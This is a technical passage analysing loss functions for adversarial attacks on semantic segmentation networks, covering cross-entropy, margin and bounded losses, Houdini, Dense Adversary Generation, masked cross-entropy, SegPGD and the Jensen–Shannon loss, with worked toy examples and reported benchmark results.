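The failure can occur even with a single pixel and a search that always finds the perturbation with the highest loss. In an example adapted from Robey and colleagues, a pixel has 21 possible classes. One permitted perturbation gives the true class a probability of 5.8%, a second class 3.8%, and each of the rest 4.8%. Another gives the true class 49% and one wrong class 51%. The cross-entropy is 2.85 under the first perturbation and 0.71 under the second, but only the second changes the label.

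They also construct a case with an actual model and budget. The image has two values, $x = (0, -1)$, and the model is linear with three classes, whose logits are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The first class is the true one, the logits start at 1, 0 and 0, and the $l_2$ budget is 0.8. Raising $x_2$ by 0.8 gives the largest cross-entropy within the budget. The logits are then 0.2, 0 and 0, and the true-class probability is 0.38, but the label is still right. Raising both values by 0.57 instead gives logits of 0.43, $-0.57$ and 0.57, which makes the label wrong even though the true-class probability is slightly higher, at 0.40.

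Replacing $-\log p_y$ with $1 - p_y$ would not help, whether there are two classes or more. For a single pixel, the same perturbation maximizes every loss that depends only on $p_y$ and rises as $p_y$ falls. With two classes, that perturbation mislabels the pixel if any allowed perturbation can, because the pixel is wrong exactly when $p_y$ drops below one half. With three or more classes, the attacker has to consider the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class.

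Robey and colleagues prove that the margin is an exact objective for a single label. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class to raise that class's logit above the true class's, then keeps the best result. If the searches find their maxima and none of them changes the label, no permitted perturbation can. They tested BETA on CIFAR-10, a classification dataset with ten classes. Against the best checkpoint of an adversarially trained model, ten-step PGD with the usual loss left 46.7% of test images correctly classified, forty-step PGD left 45.9% and ten-step BETA left 43.6%. BETA's nine searches took 90 gradient steps per image, though, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation. An exact objective also does not guarantee a better attack when the search may stop short of the maximum, and on the last checkpoint of the same training run, ten-step PGD left 39.9%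 correctly classified while BETA left 40.2%.

The proof does not extend to segmentation, because each of the $N$ pixels would need its own wrong class, which gives $(K-1)^N$ combinations to search separately. An attacker can avoid this search by comparing the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class at each pixel, but must then sum the margins, and that sum is again a different quantity from the number of mislabeled pixels.

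### A bound on the attacker's side

Robey and colleagues conclude that an attacker should maximise a lower bound on the errors and leave upper bounds to the developer. The loss $1 - p_y$ supplies such a bound for segmentation, and the derivation is short. Because a correct pixel has $p_y \ge 1/K$, the product $K p_n$ is at least 1 for every correct pixel, and at least 0 for every wrong one. The number of correct pixels is therefore at most $K \sum_n p_n$, which leaves

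$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n(\delta) \;\ge\; N - K \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n(\delta)$$

Raising the sum of $1 - p_n$ lowers the sum of $p_n$ by the same amount, so an attacker who climbs the bounded loss is also lifting a floor under the wrong-pixel count. Cross-entropy provides no comparable floor. (The same bounded loss appears as one member, $q = 0$, of the family of losses that Matyasko and colleagues use.)

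The floor is somewhat useful with two classes but extremely loose with 21, where it is above zero only if the average true-class probability over the whole image is below $1/21$, or 4.8%. Proving that half the pixels are wrong requires an average of at most 2.4%, and proving that 90% are wrong requires an average below 0.5%. Suppose an attack has made every pixel of an image wrong and left each with $p_y = 0.2$. The inequality then gives a lower bound of $-3.2N$ on the number of wrong pixels, which is useless. On ADE20K, with 150 classes, the average has to fall below 0.67% for the floor to be above zero.

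No tighter floor can be derived from the same sum, because the count nearly equals the floor when some pixels are correct with $p_y$ barely above $1/K$ and all the others are wrong with $p_y$ near 0. There is also a ceiling. Every wrong pixel has $1 - p_y \ge 1/2$, so the count is at most twice the summed bounded loss. When the average true-class probability is between $1/K$ and $1/2$, the floor is at or below zero and the ceiling is at or above $N$. For 21 classes, any average from 4.8% to 50% is therefore compatible with every possible count.

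The floor does show that the bounded loss is tied to the count when nearly all the true-class probabilities are close to zero. With a large perturbation budget, an attack on a standard model may push them that low. But if an adversarially trained model still labels most pixels correctly, neither loss gives the attacker a guarantee about the count.

### Three pixels

A small example separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the search. An image has three pixels and two classes, and the attacker chooses one number $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1. Pixel A has the margin $1 - 9\delta$, and pixels B and C each have the margin $0.5 + 1.5\delta$. A is therefore wrong when $\delta > 1/9$, and B and C are wrong when $\delta < -1/3$. No $\delta$ satisfies both conditions, so the attacker can mislabel at most two pixels, which any $\delta$ below $-1/3$ achieves.

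With two classes, a pixel with margin $m$ has true-class probability $1/(1 + e^{-m})$ and cross-entropy $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. At $\delta = 1$, the margins of pixels A, B and C are $-8$, 2 and 2. Their cross-entropies are 8.00, 0.13 and 0.13, which sum to 8.25 before rounding. At $\delta = -1$, the margins are 10, $-1$ and $-1$. Pixel A's cross-entropy is nearly zero and B and C have 1.31 each, for a sum of 2.63.

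| $\delta$ | Wrong pixels | Summed cross-entropy | Summed $1 - p_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 2 (B and C) | 2.63 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| 0.4 | 1 (A) | 3.25 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1 (A) | 8.25 | 1.24 |

The summed cross-entropy is thus largest at $\delta = 1$, where one pixel is wrong, and its value there is more than three times its value for the attack that makes two pixels wrong. This is due to pixel A alone, which became wrong at $\delta = 1/9$ and whose loss kept growing after that without adding to the count. Gu and colleagues give this as the reason a larger loss need not mean more wrong pixels in segmentation, and they track the share of wrong pixels during an attack instead. Summing the negative margins, without the logarithm, gives $6\delta - 2$, which is also largest at $\delta = 1$.

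The summed bounded loss has its maximum at $\delta = -1$, where the count is also highest. No pixel can add more than 1 to the sum, so A cannot outweigh B and C together. However, an attack that starts from the unperturbed image, $\delta = 0$, does not reach this maximum. The slope at $\delta = 0$ is about $+1.06$, mostly because A's margin reacts so strongly to $\delta$. The attack therefore increases $\delta$, flips A, and stops near $\delta = 0.4$, at a local maximum of 1.43. To reach the global maximum of 1.46, it would have to go back through $\delta = 0$, lowering the loss along the way. The attacker still ends with one wrong pixel, as with cross-entropy.

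Random starts do not favour the bounded loss here either. If the steps are small enough to follow the slope, ascent reaches $\delta = -1$ from any start to the left of about $-0.09$ for cross-entropy and about $-0.15$ for the bounded loss. A uniformly random start satisfies this 45% of the time for cross-entropy and 43% of the time for the bounded loss. But if an attacker tries several starts, keeping the result with the highest cross-entropy discards the better attack, while keeping the one with the highest bounded loss retains it. Keeping the result with the most wrong pixels also retains it, whichever loss the runs used.

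Maximizing a lower bound on the error count can still give a poor perturbation. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, build such a bound by reflecting a training loss about the origin, and prove that PGD converges on it for two-layer networks. With two classes, reflected cross-entropy is $\log(1 - p_y)$, which is never positive and so never exceeds the number of errors. Summed over the three pixels, it has a single peak at $\delta \approx 0.24$, which ascent reaches from any starting point, but only one pixel is wrong there. Their guarantee concerns a classifier, where there is only one label to flip. Here, pixel A's reflected loss is about $-10$ at $\delta = -1$, which outweighs everything gained by flipping B and C.

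How often the search gets stuck like this in a real network has to be tested. Mądry and colleagues found some reassurance for classifiers when they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, which were handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but with very similar cross-entropy. However, this result is about the loss, and only for tasks with one label per image. Two perturbations of a street scene could have the same summed cross-entropy and very different numbers of wrong pixels.

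Even when there is only one label to change, PGD can fail to find a perturbation that would change it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that, on digit images known to be vulnerable, PGD succeeded considerably less often as the smallest perturbation that could fool the network approached the maximum allowed size. PGD would probably have done better with several random starts per image. The failures may also be partly due to the loss, since with ten possible digits, the perturbation with the largest cross-entropy need not be one that produces a wrong label.

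### Houdini, a loss built around the task

The 2017 attack Houdini was an early attempt to bring the real objective back into the loss. Cisse and colleagues wanted one recipe for any task whose score has no useful gradient, including the word error rate in speech recognition and intersection over union in segmentation. Let $g(y)$ be the model's score for the true output $y$, let $\hat y$ be the output with the highest score, which is the prediction, and let $\ell(\hat y, y)$ be the task loss, which is zero if the prediction is right. Their loss is

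$$\ell_H = \mathbb{P}_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\, g(y) - g(\hat y) < \gamma \,\big] \cdot \ell(\hat y, y)$$

Here $\gamma$ is drawn from the standard normal distribution. The probability equals $\Phi(g(\hat y) - g(y))$, where $\Phi$ is that distribution's cumulative distribution function. It rises smoothly as the prediction's score increases relative to the ground truth's.

Cisse and colleagues claim that Houdini is a lower bound on the task loss, and that it approaches the task loss as the predicted output's lead grows. Both statements are correct, since a probability is at most 1 and tends to 1 here. A stronger statement is also true. The prediction has the highest score by definition, so $g(\hat y) - g(y)$ is never negative and the probability is never below one half:

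$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(\hat y, y) \;\le\; \ell_H \;\le\; \ell(\hat y, y)$$

An attacker who found the global maximum of Houdini would cause at least half of the largest possible task loss. At the perturbation with the largest task loss, Houdini is at least half that loss. Houdini's maximum is at least as large as this value, and the task loss at that maximum is at least as large as Houdini. Maximizing cross-entropy or $1 - p_y$ doesn't guarantee this.

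The guarantee does little to help a gradient search. The task loss $\ell$ is constant until the prediction changes, so following Houdini's gradient only widens the current prediction's lead over the truth. If the prediction is right, $\ell$ is zero and so is the gradient. When Houdini is applied pixel by pixel, with a task loss of 1 for a wrong label, only pixels that are already wrong contribute to the gradient. When it is applied to the whole label map, $\ell$ is a single positive number that multiplies the entire gradient. A sign step or a normalised step removes this factor, so the task metric does not affect the direction of the attack.

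Cisse and colleagues offer a way out for untargeted attacks, which is to bring in an alternative output such as the one with the second-highest score. For a pixel this can mean comparing the true class with its strongest rival whether or not the rival is ahead. Each pixel then adds $\Phi(-m_n)$ to the loss, where $m_n$ is its margin, and correct pixels have a gradient again. The price is the original lower bound, because a correct pixel can now add up to one half while its task loss is zero. Working through the two cases gives a different pair of bounds:

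$$2\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(-m_n) - N \;\le\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \;\le\; 2\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(-m_n)$$

This lower bound does not depend on the number of classes. For 21 classes it is far more useful than the bound from $1 - p_y$, because the margin determines whether a pixel is wrong, while the true-class probability often does not. The search is no easier, however. In the three-pixel example, the loss has its maximum of 1.68 at $\delta = -1$, but ascent from $\delta = 0$ stops near $\delta = 0.31$, where the loss is 1.30 and one pixel is wrong.

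Large margins cause another difficulty, because a pixel's gradient contains the factor $e^{-m^2/2}$. In a two-class model, a pixel with a true-class probability of 99.9% has a margin of 6.9, which makes the factor about $4 \times 10^{-11}$. Such a pixel has almost no effect on the step as long as others are nearer to a boundary. Cisse and colleagues expected the factor to be close to 1 because they expected the competing scores to be close.

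The experiments compared Houdini with cross-entropy on Cityscapes images, using a segmentation network called Dilation10. They measured the root-mean-square size of the perturbation when the attack had halved the mIoU, with no fixed budget. In untargeted attacks, this size was 0.0026 with Houdini and 0.0037 with cross-entropy, so Houdini needed about 30% less. When the attacks had converged or reached 300 steps, the sizes were 0.0095 with Houdini and 0.0117 with cross-entropy. In targeted attacks, Houdini again needed a smaller perturbation to halve the mIoU, but by the end its perturbation was very slightly larger than cross-entropy's.

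Houdini had a larger advantage over the training loss in human pose estimation, where a model locates a person's joints. Attacks using Houdini reduced the share of correctly placed joints to zero in about 100 steps, while attacks using the training loss had not done so after 300. Pose models learn to reproduce a heat map for each joint, but they are usually scored on whether the predicted joint is within half a head's length of its true position. In segmentation, the training loss is already a sum over pixels of a term that rises as the true class loses probability, so it follows the score more closely and left Houdini less room for improvement.

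Later evaluations have largely left out Houdini. Halmosi and colleagues describe it among earlier attacks but did not include it in the ten they ran at a budget of 8/255, and Matyasko and colleagues did not use it as a baseline in 2026.

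## Why does cross-entropy keep pushing on pixels that are already wrong?

Cross-entropy works well as a training loss because its gradient is largest at the pixels a model gets most wrong, which are the ones a developer most wants to correct. An attacker who raises the same loss also pushes hardest on those pixels, although the attack has already succeeded there. Croce and colleagues designed attack losses that play down wrong pixels, but these losses did not improve on cross-entropy when used in adversarial training.

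### The gradient as a sum over pixels

Each PGD step follows the gradient of the summed loss with respect to the colour values. Croce and colleagues use the chain rule to split this gradient into contributions from single pixels. With $u_{n,k}$ for the logit of class $k$ at pixel $n$, it is

$$\nabla_x \sum_{n=1}^{N} L(u_n, y_n) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{n,k}} \, \nabla_x u_{n,k}$$

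The last factor, $\nabla_x u_{n,k}$, describes how one logit responds to each colour value. It depends on the model and the image but not on the loss. The factor before it is the weight the loss puts on that response, so a new attack loss can change only these weights.

For cross-entropy the weights are simple. A pixel's loss is $-\log p_y = -u_y + \log \sum_j e^{u_j}$. The first term has derivative $-1$ with respect to the true class's logit, and the second has derivative $p_k$ with respect to each logit $u_k$. Together they give

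$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial u_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

The earlier pixel shows pavement, but the model gives it probabilities of 0.67 for road, 0.24 for pavement and 0.09 for car. Its weights are 0.67, $-0.76$ and 0.09. The attack therefore pushes the road logit up and the pavement logit down, even though the model already labels the pixel as road.

Croce and colleagues describe the sum of a pixel's weights as its influence. For cross-entropy that sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. The length of the list of weights is a better measure, and it is the one they go on to bound. Its square is

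$$\|\nabla_u L_{\text{CE}}\|_2^2 = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2$$

The wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$. Their squares have the smallest sum when all $K-1$ of them are equal, which gives $(1-p_y)^2/(K-1)$. No probability exceeds 1, so each square is at most the probability itself, and the squares add up to at most $1 - p_y$. Hence

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L_{\text{CE}}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + 1 - p_y$$

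Both bounds grow as $p_y$ falls. The upper one is looser than it needs to be, because no wrong class can have more than $1-p_y$, so the squares add up to at most $(1-p_y)^2$. The length therefore lies between $(1-p_y)\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$ and $(1-p_y)\sqrt{2}$. In other words, a pixel's pull on the logits is proportional to $1 - p_y$, up to a factor of about 1.4. With 21 classes the figures are these:

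| $p_y$ | Cross-entropy | Least length | Greatest length (Croce and colleagues) | Greatest length (tightened) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.01 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

A pixel with a true-class probability of 1% thus pulls at least seven times as hard as one with 90%.

The pull levels off, however. When $p_y$ falls from 1% to 0.01%, the loss doubles but the pull grows by only about 1%. A few extreme pixels can therefore dominate the value of the loss without dominating its gradient. The larger problem is that confidently correct pixels contribute almost no pull. Suppose a tenth of an image's pixels are wrong with $p_y = 0.05$ and the rest are right with $p_y = 0.95$. Measured by $1-p_y$, the wrong pixels supply 68% of the total pull. The effect on the colours also depends on how strongly each logit responds to them,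 which the bounds don't determine.

### Harmless with one label, costly with many

An image classifier assigns one label to the whole image, so the gradient doesn't have to combine losses from many pixels. Cross-entropy gives a confidently correct label a small weight, but this doesn't slow an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. Once the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded, and further steps only waste computing time.

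Two pixels are enough to make the emphasis costly. Let there be two classes and one colour value $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1, with margins

$$m_1(\delta) = -3 - 2\delta, \qquad m_2(\delta) = 0.5 + \delta$$

Pixel 1 is wrong whatever the attacker does, and pixel 2 becomes wrong when $\delta$ drops below $-0.5$, so any $\delta$ below $-0.5$ makes both wrong. But at $\delta = 0$, pixel 1 contributes $+1.91$ to the slope of the summed cross-entropy and pixel 2 contributes only $-0.38$. The slope stays positive over the whole range, so from any starting point the attack keeps increasing the loss on pixel 1, which is wrong anyway, and ends at $\delta = 1$, where pixel 2 is correct.

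Gu and colleagues tested for this effect while attacking an adversarially trained PSPNet on Pascal VOC. At each step, they split the loss into the part from correct pixels and the part from wrong ones. Wrong pixels contributed most of the loss, and plain cross-entropy mislabeled fewer pixels than a reweighted loss did in the same number of steps. Plain PGD was also slow. Against a PSPNet that other researchers had adversarially trained with a method called DDC-AT, it cut mIoU to 28.5% in 10 steps, 19.0% in 20, 14.3% in 40 and 10.5% in 100.

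The split of the loss between wrong and correct pixels is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures the loss rather than the gradient. A pixel whose correct class has a probability of 1% has 44 times the cross-entropy of one at 90%, but only about ten times the gradient. Any successful attack will also end with most of the loss in wrong pixels, because most pixels are wrong by then.

Matyasko and colleagues ran a better test, which kept the search fixed and changed only the loss. They ran each loss for 300 steps with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. On a DDC-AT PSPNet for Pascal VOC at 1/255, plain cross-entropy left 22.7% of pixels correct, while cross-entropy restricted to the pixels that were still correct left 2.4%. On a standard PSPNet for Cityscapes at 0.25/255, the figures were 22.1% and 6.5%. There was almost no difference on an adversarially trained UPerNet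 for Pascal VOC at 4/255, where plain cross-entropy left 89.0% and the restricted version left 89.2%.

### Dropping the wrong pixels

The restriction is almost as old as attacks on segmentation. Xie and colleagues built it into their 2017 attack, Dense Adversary Generation, which works as follows.

1. For each image, draw a random rule that assigns every class a different class. The rule gives each pixel a wrong label to aim for.
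2. Run the model on the current image and list the pixels that it still labels correctly. This list is the active set.
3. For every active pixel, take the gradient of the aimed-for class's logit minus the gradient of the true class's logit, and add these up.
4. Rescale the sum so that the largest change to any colour value is half a colour level, and add it to the image.
5. Stop when the active set is empty or after 200 steps.

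A pixel leaves the active set as soon as it is mislabeled, even if the wrong label is not the target, and returns if it becomes correct again. Each active pixel has a weight of $-1$ on its true class and $+1$ on its target class, so a confidently correct pixel contributes as large a gradient at the logits as a borderline one. With cross-entropy, the confident pixel's gradient would be much smaller.

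The attack needed 32 steps on average against one FCN and 54 against another, and fewer than 1% of images still had active pixels at the end. The attack has no projection step, so the perturbation can grow for as long as it runs. In practice the perturbation stayed small, with a root-mean-square change per pixel of less than one colour level.

Rony and colleagues call Dense Adversary Generation a form of greedy algorithm because each step counts only the pixels that are not yet wrong. They also point out that it accumulates gradients without trying to keep the perturbation small. They measured how large a perturbation each attack needed to mislabel 99% of an image's pixels. For a standard DeepLabV3+ on Pascal VOC, the median was 5.7 colour levels with Dense Adversary Generation and 80 with PGD on cross-entropy. That gap does not isolate the benefit of dropping wrong pixels, since the two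 attacks also differ in their loss and number of steps. When they kept the same PGD search but replaced cross-entropy with a rescaled margin, the median fell to 7.2, even though wrong pixels still counted toward the loss.

Masked cross-entropy is a more direct test of the idea. Croce and colleagues define it for each pixel as

$$L_{\text{MCE}} = \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big] \cdot (-\log p_y)$$

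They also use a class-weighted version to attack mIoU. They say nobody had explored masked cross-entropy for untargeted attacks with an $l_\infty$ budget, but Gu and colleagues had already included it in their 2022 experiments, as a baseline that they rejected.

### The price of a mask

When a pixel becomes mislabeled, its cross-entropy is at least 0.69, and the mask then sets its loss to zero. The total loss therefore drops by at least 0.69 each time the attack mislabels another pixel, and it reaches its lowest possible value when every pixel is mislabeled. This means the value of the masked loss doesn't measure the attack's success, and only its gradient between these drops is useful.

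This matters for APGD, which adjusts its step size according to whether the loss rises. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient, and they use ordinary cross-entropy to track APGD's progress.

With two classes, an attacker could remove the jump by capping each pixel's cross-entropy at $\log 2$, its value at the decision boundary. The loss would then be continuous, with the same gradient as the masked loss everywhere except at the boundary. This would not fix the more serious problem, which is that nothing keeps a dropped pixel misclassified. A step that raises the loss on the remaining pixels may make it correct again. The next step then pushes it back over the boundary, and the attack can oscillate.

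The three pixels from the previous section show how. Pixel A has the margin $1 - 9\delta$, and pixels B and C each have $0.5 + 1.5\delta$. Suppose the attacker starts at $\delta = 0$ and takes sign steps of 0.2 on the masked loss. All three pixels are correct at first, and A's gradient outweighs those of B and C, so $\delta$ rises to 0.2 and A becomes wrong. The mask then removes A from the loss, and the gradients of B and C move $\delta$ back to 0, where A is correct again. The attack keeps repeating these two steps, so all three pixels are correct after any even number of steps.

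With smaller steps, the cycle would continue, but in a narrower strip around $\delta = 1/9$, where A is on its decision boundary.

### SegPGD: a weight that changes during the attack

Gu and colleagues wanted to put most of the effort on correct pixels without letting go of the wrong ones. Their attack, SegPGD, maximises

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N} \sum_{n \in P^T} L_n + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{n \in P^F} L_n$$

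where $L_n$ is the cross-entropy of pixel $n$, $P^T$ is the set of correct pixels and $P^F$ the set of wrong ones. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives masked cross-entropy, and $\lambda = 1/2$ gives ordinary cross-entropy up to a constant factor. The attack moves from one to the other over its $T$ steps. At step $t$ it does the following:

1. Run the model on the current perturbed image and sort the pixels into correct and wrong.
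2. Set $\lambda(t) = (t-1)/(2T)$.
3. Compute the weighted loss and its gradient.
4. Take a sign step and project back to the budget, as in ordinary PGD.

At the first step $\lambda$ is zero, so only the correct pixels count. At the last step it is just under one half, so the two groups count almost equally. Gu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic and an exponential schedule:

$$\lambda(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\Big(1 + \frac{t-1}{T}\Big), \qquad \lambda(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(2^{(t-1)/T} - 1\Big)$$

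On all three schedules, $\lambda$ starts at zero and approaches one half. Halfway through the attack, it is 0.25 on the linear schedule, 0.29 on the logarithmic and 0.21 on the exponential. The curves are close, so it is not surprising that Gu and colleagues found all three similarly effective.

SegPGD prioritises correct pixels for less of the attack than the formula suggests, because $\lambda$ multiplies a gradient that is already larger for wrong pixels. A wrong pixel at $p_y = 0.01$ pulls on the logits roughly in proportion to $0.99\lambda$, and a correct one at $p_y = 0.9$ roughly in proportion to $0.1(1-\lambda)$. The two pulls are equal at $\lambda \approx 0.09$. On the linear schedule, the wrong pixel pulls harder from about 18% of the way through the attack, and more than three times as hard by the halfway point.

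Ten sign steps of 0.2 from $\delta = 0$ give these results in the two small examples, where two wrong pixels is the maximum in each:

| Attack loss | Two pixels: final $\delta$, wrong pixels | Three pixels: final $\delta$, wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.0, one wrong | 1.0, one wrong |
| Masked cross-entropy | $-0.6$, two wrong | 0, none wrong |
| SegPGD, linear schedule | 0.4, one wrong | 1.0, one wrong |

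In the three-pixel example, SegPGD lets A become correct again once, but by the fourth step $\lambda$ is large enough to keep it wrong. In the two-pixel example, SegPGD makes both pixels wrong at the third step, but pixel 2 becomes correct again as the loss comes to resemble ordinary cross-entropy. An attacker who kept the perturbation with the most wrong pixels, instead of the last one, would have two wrong pixels in the two-pixel example. In the three-pixel example, this would also keep one wrong pixel that the mask otherwise loses, though no attack in the table reaches two.

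In their ablation, Gu and colleagues compared the schedules with ordinary cross-entropy, with the mask, and with constant values of $\lambda$ such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The linear schedule lowered mIoU more than all of these baselines. They explain that a small constant weight fails for the same reason as the mask, which is that once most pixels are wrong, too little of the gradient goes toward keeping them wrong, and some become correct again. They judged the schedules by mIoU, so the ablation does not directly show which schedule produces the most wrong pixels.

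They also report that SegPGD outperforms Dense Adversary Generation. For that comparison, they ran Dense Adversary Generation with projected gradient descent on only the correctly classified pixels, so the result is better evidence about masking than about Xie and colleagues' original procedure.

Matyasko and colleagues got a different result with the mask. They attacked four PSPNets, two standard and two trained with DDC-AT, at three budgets each. Masked cross-entropy left fewer correct pixels than SegPGD in all twelve cases. On the DDC-AT model for Pascal VOC at 1/255, for example, it left 2.4% correct, compared with 10.1% for SegPGD. A likely reason for the disagreement is the search method. Gu and colleagues used a fixed step of 0.01, about a third of their budget of 8/255, and large fixed steps make the oscillation that a mask causes more likely. APGD, by contrast, shortens its steps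 when progress stalls. The two studies also differ in their models, budgets and accuracy measures, so the search may not be the whole explanation.

### An argument about the first step

Gu and colleagues support SegPGD with what they call a convergence analysis, which begins with the first step, where $\lambda = 0$. They argue that nearly all pixels the model mislabels in the original image will stay wrong after a small change, whichever loss the attacker uses. SegPGD can therefore compute the step from the correct pixels alone, while ordinary PGD also includes the wrong ones. They conclude that SegPGD produces more wrong pixels than PGD after one step. For the later steps, they note only that SegPGD continues to put more weight on correct pixels.

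That is a reason to expect a good start, but it does not prove convergence. A convergence proof would show where the sequence of perturbations ends up, or how fast it gets there. Here the loss changes at every step as $\lambda$ grows, and it jumps whenever a pixel switches between correctly labeled and mislabeled. The two-pixel example also shows that a better first step does not guarantee a better last step.

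Even the claim about the first step is not always true, because the step that most raises the correct pixels' summed loss need not flip the most of them. Suppose three pixels have margins of $0.1 + \delta$, $2 - 9\delta$ and $-2 + \delta$, so that only the third starts out wrong. With $\lambda = 0$, the second pixel's gradient is larger than the first's, so a step of 0.2 raises $\delta$ and flips neither pixel. With ordinary cross-entropy, the third pixel's gradient reverses the direction of the step, which lowers $\delta$ and makes the first pixel wrong.

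The claim holds up better as a description of what usually happens. Gu and colleagues tested it with single-step attacks, which cannot lose pixels gained earlier in the attack. They compared the fast gradient sign method on all pixels with the same method on only the correctly labeled ones, using two architectures on two datasets. Leaving out the wrong pixels lowered mIoU by a further 4.8 to 6.0 points on standard models and by 0.9 to 2.9 points on adversarially trained ones. The gain on standard models is large given how few pixels they mislabel without an attack. It fits the earlier calculation, in which a mislabeled tenth of the image supplied two thirds of the pull.

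### Does a mask suit large budgets?

Croce and colleagues suggest that the best treatment of wrong pixels depends on the perturbation budget. They conjecture that with a large budget, most wrong pixels lie far beyond the decision boundary and are unlikely to become correct again, so a mask can safely exclude them from the loss. With a small budget, the attack cannot push pixels that far, so many wrong pixels stay close to the boundary and the loss should keep some weight on them.

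The evidence comes from comparing masked cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a loss that gives a pixel smoothly less weight as it becomes more confidently wrong. At a perturbation bound of 4/255, the Jensen–Shannon loss left fewer correct pixels on all six adversarially trained models tested. At 12/255, masked cross-entropy left fewer on all six. At 8/255, the Jensen–Shannon loss did better on three models and masked cross-entropy on two, with one tie.

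The pattern is less consistent on other models. The table gives the percentage of correct pixels that remained, first for the mask and then for the Jensen–Shannon loss. The last row comes from Matyasko and colleagues and the others from Croce and colleagues. The budgets are 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 in the first two rows and 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 in the last two.

| Model | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
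|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC, adversarially trained | 89.2 / 88.7 | 74.0 / 73.9 | 31.5 / 38.6 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K, adversarially trained | 56.9 / 55.6 | 36.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 11.2 |
| UPerNet, Pascal VOC, standard | 71.2 / 72.4 | 33.2 / 36.7 | 5.9 / 8.2 |
| PSPNet, Pascal VOC, DDC-AT | 67.0 / 68.2 | 27.7 / 33.1 | 2.4 / 5.0 |

In every row, the mask's relative performance is best at the largest budget, as conjectured. But on the standard UPerNet and the DDC-AT PSPNet, the mask is ahead even at the smallest budget, where about 70% of the pixels are still correct. On Segmenter, it is behind at the middle budget, where only about 35% are still correct. So neither the size of the budget nor the share of pixels still correct is enough to predict which loss will do better.

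SegPGD, which also keeps some weight on wrong pixels, gives similar results. Matyasko and colleagues ran it on three of the adversarially trained models from Croce and colleagues. On all three, it left fewer correct pixels than the mask at 4/255 and 8/255, and more at 12/255. This supports the conjecture with a different loss, but on the same models.

The exceptions may fit the proposed mechanism. A standard model's logits can change sharply under a tiny perturbation, so its wrong pixels may end up far from the decision boundary even at a budget of 0.25/255, while those of an adversarially trained model may stay close to it at 4/255. If so, the distance of the wrong pixels from the boundary determines which loss works better, and the budget matters only because it affects that distance. Croce and colleagues infer the mechanism from final accuracies alone. A direct test would record the margins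 of the wrong pixels during an attack and count how many become correct again at each step.

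## Can the loss itself decide how much each pixel counts?

Masked cross-entropy and SegPGD split pixels into correctly and incorrectly classified groups and give every pixel in a group the same weight. They therefore treat a pixel that has only just crossed its decision boundary like one with a true-class probability of 1%. Three other attacks instead use a weight that varies smoothly with the model's output. One uses the angle between two vectors, one a distance between probability distributions, and one a generalised logarithm. All three can be written as the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a pixel weight, which makes them easy to compare.

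### One formula for the weight

Take any loss $f(p_y)$ that depends only on the true-class probability. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the pixel's logits is $f'(p_y)\,\nabla_u p_y$. For cross-entropy, $f'(p_y) = -1/p_y$. Dividing one gradient by the other gives

$$\nabla_u f(p_y) = w(p_y)\,\nabla_u L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad w(p_y) = -p_y\, f'(p_y)$$

Cross-entropy has weight 1. The bounded loss $1-p_y$ has $f' = -1$, so its weight is $p_y$. Every loss of this kind pushes a pixel's logits in the same direction as cross-entropy and differs only in the strength of the push.

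A sign step ignores the overall scale of the gradient, so only the ratios between pixels' weights matter. The weighted loss gradient at a pixel's logits has a length equal to the pixel's weight times the length of its cross-entropy gradient. The latter length is roughly proportional to $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the pixel's label $y$.

### The Jensen–Shannon loss

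Croce and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They compare the model's distribution $p$ at a pixel with the label distribution $e_y$, which gives the true class probability 1 and every other class 0. With $m = (p + e_y)/2$ for the average of the two, the loss is

$$L_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(e_y \,\|\, m), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_k a_k \log\frac{a_k}{b_k}$$

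For a wrong class, $m_k = p_k/2$, so the class contributes $p_k \log 2$ to the first divergence. These contributions add up to $(1-p_y)\log 2$ however the probability is divided among the wrong classes. The loss therefore depends on $p_y$ alone, and collecting the terms gives

$$L_{\text{JS}} = \log 2 + \tfrac12\big[\,p_y \log p_y - (1+p_y)\log(1+p_y)\,\big]$$

This is 0 when the model is certain of the right class and approaches $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ as $p_y$ goes to 0, so no pixel can contribute more than that. The derivative is $\tfrac12 \log\frac{p_y}{1+p_y}$, and the formula for the weight then gives

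$$w_{\text{JS}}(p_y) = \frac{p_y}{2}\log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$$

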